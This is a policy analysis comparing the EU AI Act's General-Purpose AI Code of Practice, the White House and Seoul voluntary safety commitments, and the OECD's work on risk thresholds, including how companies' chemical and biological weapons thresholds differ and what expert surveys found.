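# Keeping the EU Code of Practice, voluntary AI commitments and OECD risk-threshold work consistent

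## The three instruments and the ways they can diverge

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and since 2023 governments and international organisations have asked them to look for severe risks in their models and to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. The requests come in several overlapping documents, which differ in whom they address and in what happens to a company that ignores them. Companies can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies have also made voluntary commitments to governments, above all at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works mainly on economic policy, has gathered views on where to set risk thresholds. It has also built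 a reporting scheme around a code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted in 2023.

| Instrument | Author | Date | Addressees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Independent experts, convened by the Commission's AI Office | 10 July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market; the safety chapter is for the most advanced models only | Voluntary, but a route to showing compliance with binding law |
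| White House commitments | Companies, with the US government | 2023 | Companies developing generative AI models | None |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, with the UK and South Korean governments | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen organisations at first, more since | None |
| OECD threshold work | OECD staff and research partners | Consultation and survey 2024, results August 2025 | Policymakers; it asks nothing of developers | None |
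| Reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct | OECD, for the G7 | Pilot July to September 2024 | Organisations developing advanced AI that choose to report | None |

In the earliest commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on the first day of the summit, and added more organisations to the list in February 2025. In the text, also archived by AGORA (2024), the signatories undertake to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A safety framework of this kind, or company framework, states which severe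 risks a developer tracks and what it will do about them.

Governments made a parallel promise at Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two months later, the OECD and its partners opened the *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. This work has so far produced evidence and vocabulary, but no threshold that a company could breach. The reporting framework places more demands on companies, but only on those that volunteer. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* records that twenty organisations from ten countries took part in the framework's pilot.

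### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. The definition, reproduced alongside Article 55, covers any model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream products. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Seoul commitments have no such exemption, and their signatories promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate".

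A smaller group of models carries extra duties because of systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the chain of products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

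"High-impact capabilities" can't be measured directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. The current wording of Article 51, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per model parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data). By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens is just above the threshold.

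The Commission can depart from the presumption in either direction. A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument unsubstantiated, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

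It is doubtful whether the 10^25 compute threshold is in the right place. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reported that the Code's drafters expected the strictest rules to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time, while about 33 models would have exceeded the threshold at that point. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one provider may have several models. Even so, Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, calls the threshold a crude proxy. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because each year more models exceed it without being close to the most advanced. The Seoul commitments instead apply to "frontier AI", meaning models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced ones, so an older model can drop out of their scope while the AI Act still covers it.

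### Compute, capability, risk and red lines

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which came out of the OECD's consultation and an accompanying expert survey, defines a threshold as a predefined point above which further mitigations become necessary. Few people dispute this general meaning, but difficulties arise in choosing what to measure.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The standard example is the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and an outsider can check it fairly easily, but the figure is only indirect evidence of what the finished model can do.

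A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, usually tied to the safeguards required once the model reaches it. A company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it will release the model only with filters on biological questions and stronger protection against theft. Schuett and colleagues warn that people use the term in two ways. Some mean the ability and the adequate safeguards together, so a capable but well-protected model has not exceeded the threshold. Others mean the ability alone, so the same model has exceeded it. A company that reports exceeding a threshold could therefore mean that it has an emergency because its safeguards are inadequate, or that it has reached a routine step in its plan.

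A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop held with the UK AI Security Institute, cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Some participants doubted that anyone could soon set a similar figure for AI, because it has little incident history and too many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

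The term "red line" has no agreed definition either. Schuett and colleagues use it for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They take their examples from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists. One is that no AI should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help.

In principle, a regulator could connect the types of threshold by fixing a tolerable level of risk and working back to the capability that would exceed it. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt some attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success by one in 10,000. The model then adds roughly a one in 100 chance of a successful attack each year, or one in 1,000 if safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. All of these inputs are guesses, and a second developer that accepts the same limit on risk but expects 1,000 attempts will set a different capability threshold.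 Agreement on acceptable risk would therefore not by itself give companies the same thresholds. Participants in the OECD workshop raised this problem of translating between levels of abstraction.

### What the Code does in law

Calling the Code "voluntary" is misleading because, although providers can choose whether to sign it, the duties behind it are legally binding. Article 53 of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy, among other things, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack.

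Articles 53(4) and 55(2) then give providers the same three ways of showing that they comply:

- Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance.
- A provider that complies with a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, gets a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the obligations.
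- A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Only the harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance. The law treats a provider that follows the standard as compliant on the points it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A provider that follows the Code has good evidence to offer, but the Commission can still find it insufficient. The Code's objectives, in the text that Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

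Summaries of the Act often miss this. For example, the EU AI Act website's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, in a copy still online, says that compliance with a code "will serve as a presumption of conformity". EU legislators have since rejected that reading. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its recital 41, in the version from the Council of the EU (2026), states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not create duties, but this one is consistent with the wording of Articles 53 and 55.

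The same amendment removed a power that might have given the Code more weight. Article 56 of the EU AI Act formerly let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and publishes its view. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice", which could cause confusion. Under Recital 41, providers can rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

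The Code is already an official way to comply with the AI Act. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reported that the Commission confirmed this status on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, and listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the first signatories. According to the European Commission, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance by other means. This is a real advantage in dealing with the Commission, which also enforces the Act, but it gives no immunity. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), an entry in its policy database, classes the Code as a "co-regulatory instrument", which is about right.

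### Six kinds of divergence

Documents with similar aims can still differ on six points, and a company may find that they agree on one and differ widely on another.

- Who the rules cover: the AI Act applies to any provider that places a covered model on the EU market, while the Seoul commitments apply to organisations that signed.
- Which risks count: systemic risk extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole, while the Seoul text speaks of "severe risks" and leaves much of the selection to each company.
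- How developers measure thresholds: the Code uses systemic risk tiers, measurable levels that rest at least on capabilities, while Seoul signatories may choose among capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts and other factors.
- What evidence is good enough: Article 55 calls for standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation with documented adversarial testing, while Seoul signatories consider internal and external test results "as appropriate".
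- When reports are due, and to whom: the Code has signatories report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market, while the Seoul commitments provide for publication and for sharing more detail with home governments, mostly without dates.
- What follows a breach: a provider that violates the AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, the removal of its model from the market, while a company that breaks a Seoul commitment risks its reputation.

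"Breach" can mean that a model exceeded a threshold or that its developer broke the rules, and the two are easy to confuse. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold can still follow every rule by stopping the release as promised, and a developer that fails to test can break the rules even if no model exceeds a threshold.

### Identical rules and interoperable rules

The fragmentation that matters to a developer occurs when the same conduct or evidence counts differently under each instrument. Authorities could fix this by all adopting the same text. A more modest aim is to make the rules interoperable, so that one piece of work satisfies several of them even though their texts differ.

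Machinery with AI in it is an example from a neighbouring field of EU law. It faced overlapping requirements from the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the legislators kept both laws. According to recital 42 of the Digital Omnibus, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity under the machinery rules, until those rules have AI standards of their own.

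For frontier models, the equivalent would be an evaluation that a developer runs once and writes up for the AI Office, its own public framework and the OECD's reporting scheme. This works best when the evaluation is designed to meet the strictest instrument. A test rigorous enough for Article 55 will normally satisfy the Seoul commitments, but a test that a company considered "appropriate" under Seoul may be too thin or too late for the AI Office. Regulators can also interpret the same wording differently. For example, two regulators can both require a report "without undue delay" but disagree about whether a week is too long.

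Sharing work also helps more with some of the six differences than with others. It can deal with evidence and much of the reporting, but each authority must still decide whether a law covers a particular model and what penalty follows. Even with evidence, someone has to agree to accept work done for someone else, which is why Prović lists mutual recognition of assessments among the things governments still need to arrange.

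Two provisions in the instruments encourage consistency, but neither is strong. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", but it can take an approach into account and then depart from it. Seoul signatories agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party, but this will have little effect until governments agree on thresholds of their own.

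## The Seoul commitments and companies' own thresholds

In their first AI safety pledges to the White House, in July 2023, companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities but did not specify what test result would stop a release. They promised to do so at Seoul ten months later. Each company could choose its own threshold, and the largest developers' choices now differ in level and wording.

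### From the White House to Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July 2023 pledges. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, companies promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to share information about risks. For security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The trust commitments range from labelling AI-generated images to researching societal risks.

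The first round of pledges, in July, covered models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the second round, in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company well behind the leaders therefore took on duties for its next model, even if that model was weaker than GPT-4.

The G7 also adopted its Hiroshima Code of Conduct that autumn, and at the UK's Bletchley Park summit four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

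Before the Seoul summit, some companies had begun to write their own thresholds. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework that December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. At Seoul, sixteen companies made a similar commitment.

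### What companies promised at Seoul

In the second of the Seoul text's eight numbered paragraphs, signatories commit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", to check whether a model has breached them, and to monitor how close it is to doing so. They also agree to explain how they decided on the thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. A closing note in the copy archived by AGORA adds that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

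The text does not specify who deems a risk intolerable, so in practice the company does. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. The first sixteen signatories have their headquarters in six countries: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. A company that consults only its home government may never learn what the other five would tolerate. Companies need only explain "how, if at all," they involve academics, civil society and the public.

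The definition of a home government also narrows the clause on international consistency, which covers only agreements to which that government is party. The EU AI Act is a Union law to which the United States is not party, so an American company can honour this clause without considering the Code. The shared thresholds that governments promised at Seoul could eventually fill this gap. The UK government mentioned help with building biological and chemical weapons as one of the risks these thresholds would cover. Companies separately promised to take international standards into account, which is a weaker duty than aligning with them.

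Under the fourth paragraph, a company should continue to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below its threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve this, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a strong promise, but the same company sets the threshold, estimates the risk and judges the safeguards. The preamble also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish the change and their reasons, so a company approaching its own threshold could apparently raise it and still comply.

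Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had promised to but had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

### Three sets of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

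The published frameworks have similar structures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in every policy it first studied, along with security and deployment measures tied to them. But the thresholds themselves differ, and chemical and biological weapons are a good example because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all track them.

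The current documents are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The OpenAI thresholds below come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements and uses alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
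|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant, but not severe, harm | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats |
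| Higher threshold | Lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, for a weapon as harmful as Covid-19 or worse | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Point of comparison | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold only) | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |

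Google's two levels concern the same attackers and differ in the amount of harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds concern amateurs using known methods, and their higher ones concern skilled people creating something new. A model that helped only well-funded teams might therefore exceed Anthropic's higher threshold without reaching either of Google's. Google's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI includes these in the same risk category but builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

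The companies also differ on how much harm is enough to meet a threshold. Suppose a model could help a chemistry graduate make a known poison and kill 60 people. OpenAI's 2026 document defines systemic risk to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident. The model would arguably meet OpenAI's lower threshold. Anthropic generally reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so the same model might not meet either of its thresholds. Google would have to decide whether 60 deaths are "significant" or "severe".

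OpenAI acknowledges that even its own Preparedness Framework and a second company document may define catastrophic risk differently, because one follows the law and the other follows OpenAI's own practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

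### What happens above the threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI recently concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model.

Google releases a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal governance body accepts the residual risk. At the higher threshold, the body must also see a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. In assessing the risk, Google may treat a release as more acceptable if other companies' public models are equally capable and less well protected, because the release would then add little danger.

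Anthropic has gone furthest in tying its promises to those of competitors. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it will maintain its existing protections, including filters on dangerous requests and controls on access. It expects to meet its own recommendation at this threshold but does not guarantee it. At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels drawn up by RAND, a research institute, but promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses.

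Anthropic's reason is that one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors. But these promises apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and reaching a biological threshold alone does not trigger any of them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

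This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold. Anthropic can reply that the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach and that Anthropic has published its reasons for doing so. The company also promises to publish regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This policy may be more candid than a promise the company does not expect to keep, but it differs from what the company agreed to in Seoul.

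All three companies have revised their thresholds or added to them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and in May it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google narrowed its critical levels to the most serious threats. In April 2026, Google added the lower levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

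### Two studies of what companies promised and did

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept the White House pledges. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges, and applied them to 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only material the company itself published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that this material showed it had met. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

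Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. Scores were lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes are consistent with the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

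A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have done the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. Other scores are too high. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. The study can't show whether the pledges changed anything, since companies might have taken the same steps without them.

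In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies' frameworks commit them to. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0%, for a subject the framework does not mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

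Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Google scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. It would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, because even the best provisions were thin. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks users employ to get past safeguards).

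The researchers chose a deliberately demanding benchmark from industries with decades of experience, so these percentages shouldn't be read like exam marks. They also scored documents rather than conduct, so a company with careful practices but a short framework would do badly. They marked down phrases such as "we may consider", so the scoring favours firm commitments. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

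At least three of the twelve frameworks have changed since they were scored. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite that separated its plans from its recommendations. They criticised Google for having a single critical level in most areas, and Google has partly addressed this by adding a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's second document now gives a much lower figure for serious harm. These companies' published scores are therefore out of date, and a new assessment might not move them all in the same direction. Anthropic, for example, has added regular risk reports with some outside review, which should raise its governance score, but has dropped the detailed lists of future safeguards that earn points.

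### Vague promises and room to learn

Critics of the voluntary approach argue that nobody can check a promise without knowing what would break it. Wang and colleagues give the example of the White House pledge to protect children. Meta earned a point for its partnerships with child protection groups, but encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation, and the pledge does not specify which of these facts should count. The researchers blame ambiguous wording for many of their initial disagreements over scores.

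Thresholds have the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold for biological and chemical risk leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The newer document also refers to novices without giving a number. Companies can also remove thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds in cyber evaluations.

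Defenders of voluntary measures reply that in 2023 nobody knew enough to write good rules. Wang and colleagues accept that such measures let companies try different methods, and some early rules turned out badly. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the next danger level. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had not been designed to establish the margin. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed testing, and dropped the fixed margin because the science could not support it. A law passed in 2023 might have made both requirements permanent.

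Critics can cite the same episode, though. Anthropic could report a three-day delay only because it had promised a specific date, which a policy of testing "regularly" would not have set.

Another argument for flexibility is that company frameworks gave regulators working examples to borrow from, and regulators would have had fewer if companies had waited for the law. GovAI's commentary describes these frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. In the EU, they probably influenced the Code more than the AI Act, because legislators had largely settled the Act before most companies had a framework.

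This is a better defence of open-ended testing methods than of missing limits. Tests become outdated within months, so it makes sense not to fix them in advance. But a company can still state how much harm it would accept and how likely that harm may be. xAI's figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, shows that a company can state the amount of harm. The composite score of 54% suggests that many of the gaps are not due to immature science, because at least one competitor has already filled them.

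Legal enforcement may not make the wording more precise. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promises only to "consider" pausing takes on very little legal risk compared with one that promises to pause at a stated level.

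## The OECD's work on risk thresholds

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, while 27 governments promised to develop shared ones. On 26 July 2024, two months after the summit, the OECD opened an inquiry into what such thresholds might look like. It consulted the public, worked with several research partners to survey experts, and then held a panel discussion with the UK AI Security Institute.

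### Why the OECD opened the inquiry

By mid-2024, governments and companies were using different thresholds. The AI Act set a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded only the AI Act's threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had instead tied their safeguards to what a model could do.

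The OECD said in its announcement that it is hard to tell which systems pose a significant or systemic risk, and that thresholds could help. It also reported that critics found the existing compute thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and that some policy documents seemed to treat compute as a stopgap until capabilities could be measured directly. It added that companies' voluntary thresholds were useful but unenforceable.

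The OECD asked six open questions in its public consultation and did not request a figure in any of them. It asked which publications people had found useful, whether compute thresholds were appropriate, and what other types of threshold would be valuable. It also asked how governments or companies could set thresholds and measure systems against them, what a developer should have to do once a system exceeded one, and what else the OECD should keep in mind.

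### Who took part

For the survey, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's own network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them took part (43.8%), and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could also answer "I don't know" or skip a statement. The main results are average scores, so a score near zero can mean either that most people were neutral or that agreement and disagreement balanced out.

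The consultation drew 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey. It was open to anyone, but many participants already worked on the subject, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The publication they recommended most often was a 2024 paper on risk thresholds by Schuett, Leonie Koessler and Markus Anderljung. The field is small, and the consultation and survey are less independent than they look.

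About two-thirds of the survey participants who gave a country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the results are weak evidence of what experts in China or India would accept. Schuett and colleagues also did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea. They acknowledge that a questionnaire with 98 statements about thresholds may have implied that they are, and some participants volunteered doubts. They call the results "suggestive rather than authoritative", which seems right. The results are still useful for comparing options, since the same bias in favour of thresholds applied to all of them.

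### What the experts agreed on

Participants agreed most strongly (1.56) that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold. They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that rest on explicit arguments (1.42). Participants agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them (1.44). To check companies' risks, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

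Participants clearly supported "internationally harmonised" thresholds, which scored 1.14, although at least five other qualities scored higher. The statement they rated was that thresholds in different countries should, "as much as possible, be set in similar ways". Two countries could use the same method and still arrive at different limits, so the score is better evidence for a common method than for a common number. Participants gave less support to the statement that thresholds should be numerical values or ranges, which scored 0.62. On that statement, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest proportion for any statement.

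They strongly supported having some level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but they wanted different thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), and rejected a single threshold (-0.67). OpenAI's definition of systemic risk already has separate figures for deaths and financial losses. A common international limit would probably need several figures too.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. Participants supported a lower threshold, below which a developer needs no further safeguards (0.91). Between this and the upper threshold, they wanted developers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (0.90), which means adding safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Together, these answers imply two thresholds, but the statement that there should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks, scored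 0.02. Perhaps some participants took it to mean exactly two tiers. The survey is a poor guide to how many tiers a common scheme should have.

Participants also disagreed about what should follow when a model exceeds a risk threshold. They agreed that the developer should examine the system further before deploying it (1.49), but were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether current risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The Seoul commitments contain such a rule. Support for stopping was stronger for capability triggers. Participants favoured a pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place (0.83), and more so if it crosses a red line (1.27).

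No source for the threshold numbers stood out. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) had nearly equal, moderate support. Participants were neutral about using the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving (-0.02). Governments that wanted a common risk threshold would first have to agree on how to set it, because these methods could easily produce different thresholds.

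### Who should set thresholds

Participants rated five arrangements for setting thresholds:

| Who sets the thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

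The arrangement respondents liked least is close to the one in the Seoul commitments. It had the lowest score of all 98 statements. Other participants don't seem to have simply outvoted industry, because Schuett and colleagues don't list this question among those with the largest gaps between private-sector and other respondents.

The EU's approach resembles the fourth arrangement, which the researchers illustrated with governments setting outer bounds and general guidance while companies set individual thresholds. In the EU, the law sets the duties, and each company that signs the Code defines its own systemic risk tiers. Survey participants were neutral about this arrangement, so the survey gives the EU approach more support than the Seoul one, but not much. Independent experts drafted the Code, which is a step towards the panels that participants preferred, but they left the choice of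 tiers to the companies.

None of the five options was an international body, so the survey can't show whether experts would want the OECD itself to set a threshold. Participants could support intergovernmental organisations only as a source of advice, and they did. Their support (1.19) was slightly higher than for advice from AI companies (1.12) and lower than for advice from academics (1.43). Critics of wide consultation pointed out that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

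### Where the private sector disagreed

Schuett and colleagues compared private-sector respondents with everyone else and listed five statements on which the two groups differed:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models, whose weights are broadly available | -0.417 | 0.515 |
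| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
| The limits of current tests make it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 |

These gaps are probably not due to chance, even with 98 statements to compare. If the confidence intervals in the paper are the usual 95% ones, each gap is more than three times its standard error. (The paper starts the first statement's interval at -0.148, evidently a misprint for -1.48.) But the private-sector group had only about 25 people (21.6% of those who gave a sector), and not all of them worked for AI developers. Participants who agreed to be named include staff of Google and Microsoft, but also of the accounting firm PwC. The table is therefore only rough evidence of what the leading AI companies think.

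The first gap is in how the AI Act decides which models get extra duties. Experts overall agreed that compute alone is too crude to show that a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20). The AI Act uses compute more narrowly, since a model above 10^25 FLOP faces more scrutiny but no automatic ban. Private-sector respondents were mildly against even this limited use. Companies can't opt out of the law, so this opposition doesn't prevent the EU from applying it. It does suggest that companies won't choose to build the same test into their own frameworks, and a developer will have to keep a separate count of training compute for the AI Office. Governments that rely on voluntary commitments will also find it hard to get companies to adopt the EU's scope.

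Both groups of respondents supported, though not equally strongly, notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold; the questionnaire's example was the AI Office. That difference matters little inside the EU, because signatories of the Code must report to the AI Office anyway. Elsewhere, notification often depends on companies' voluntary commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when it crosses risk thresholds, and to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. If companies notify only where the law requires it, the AI Office could learn of a dangerous capability before a government that relies on voluntary commitments does.

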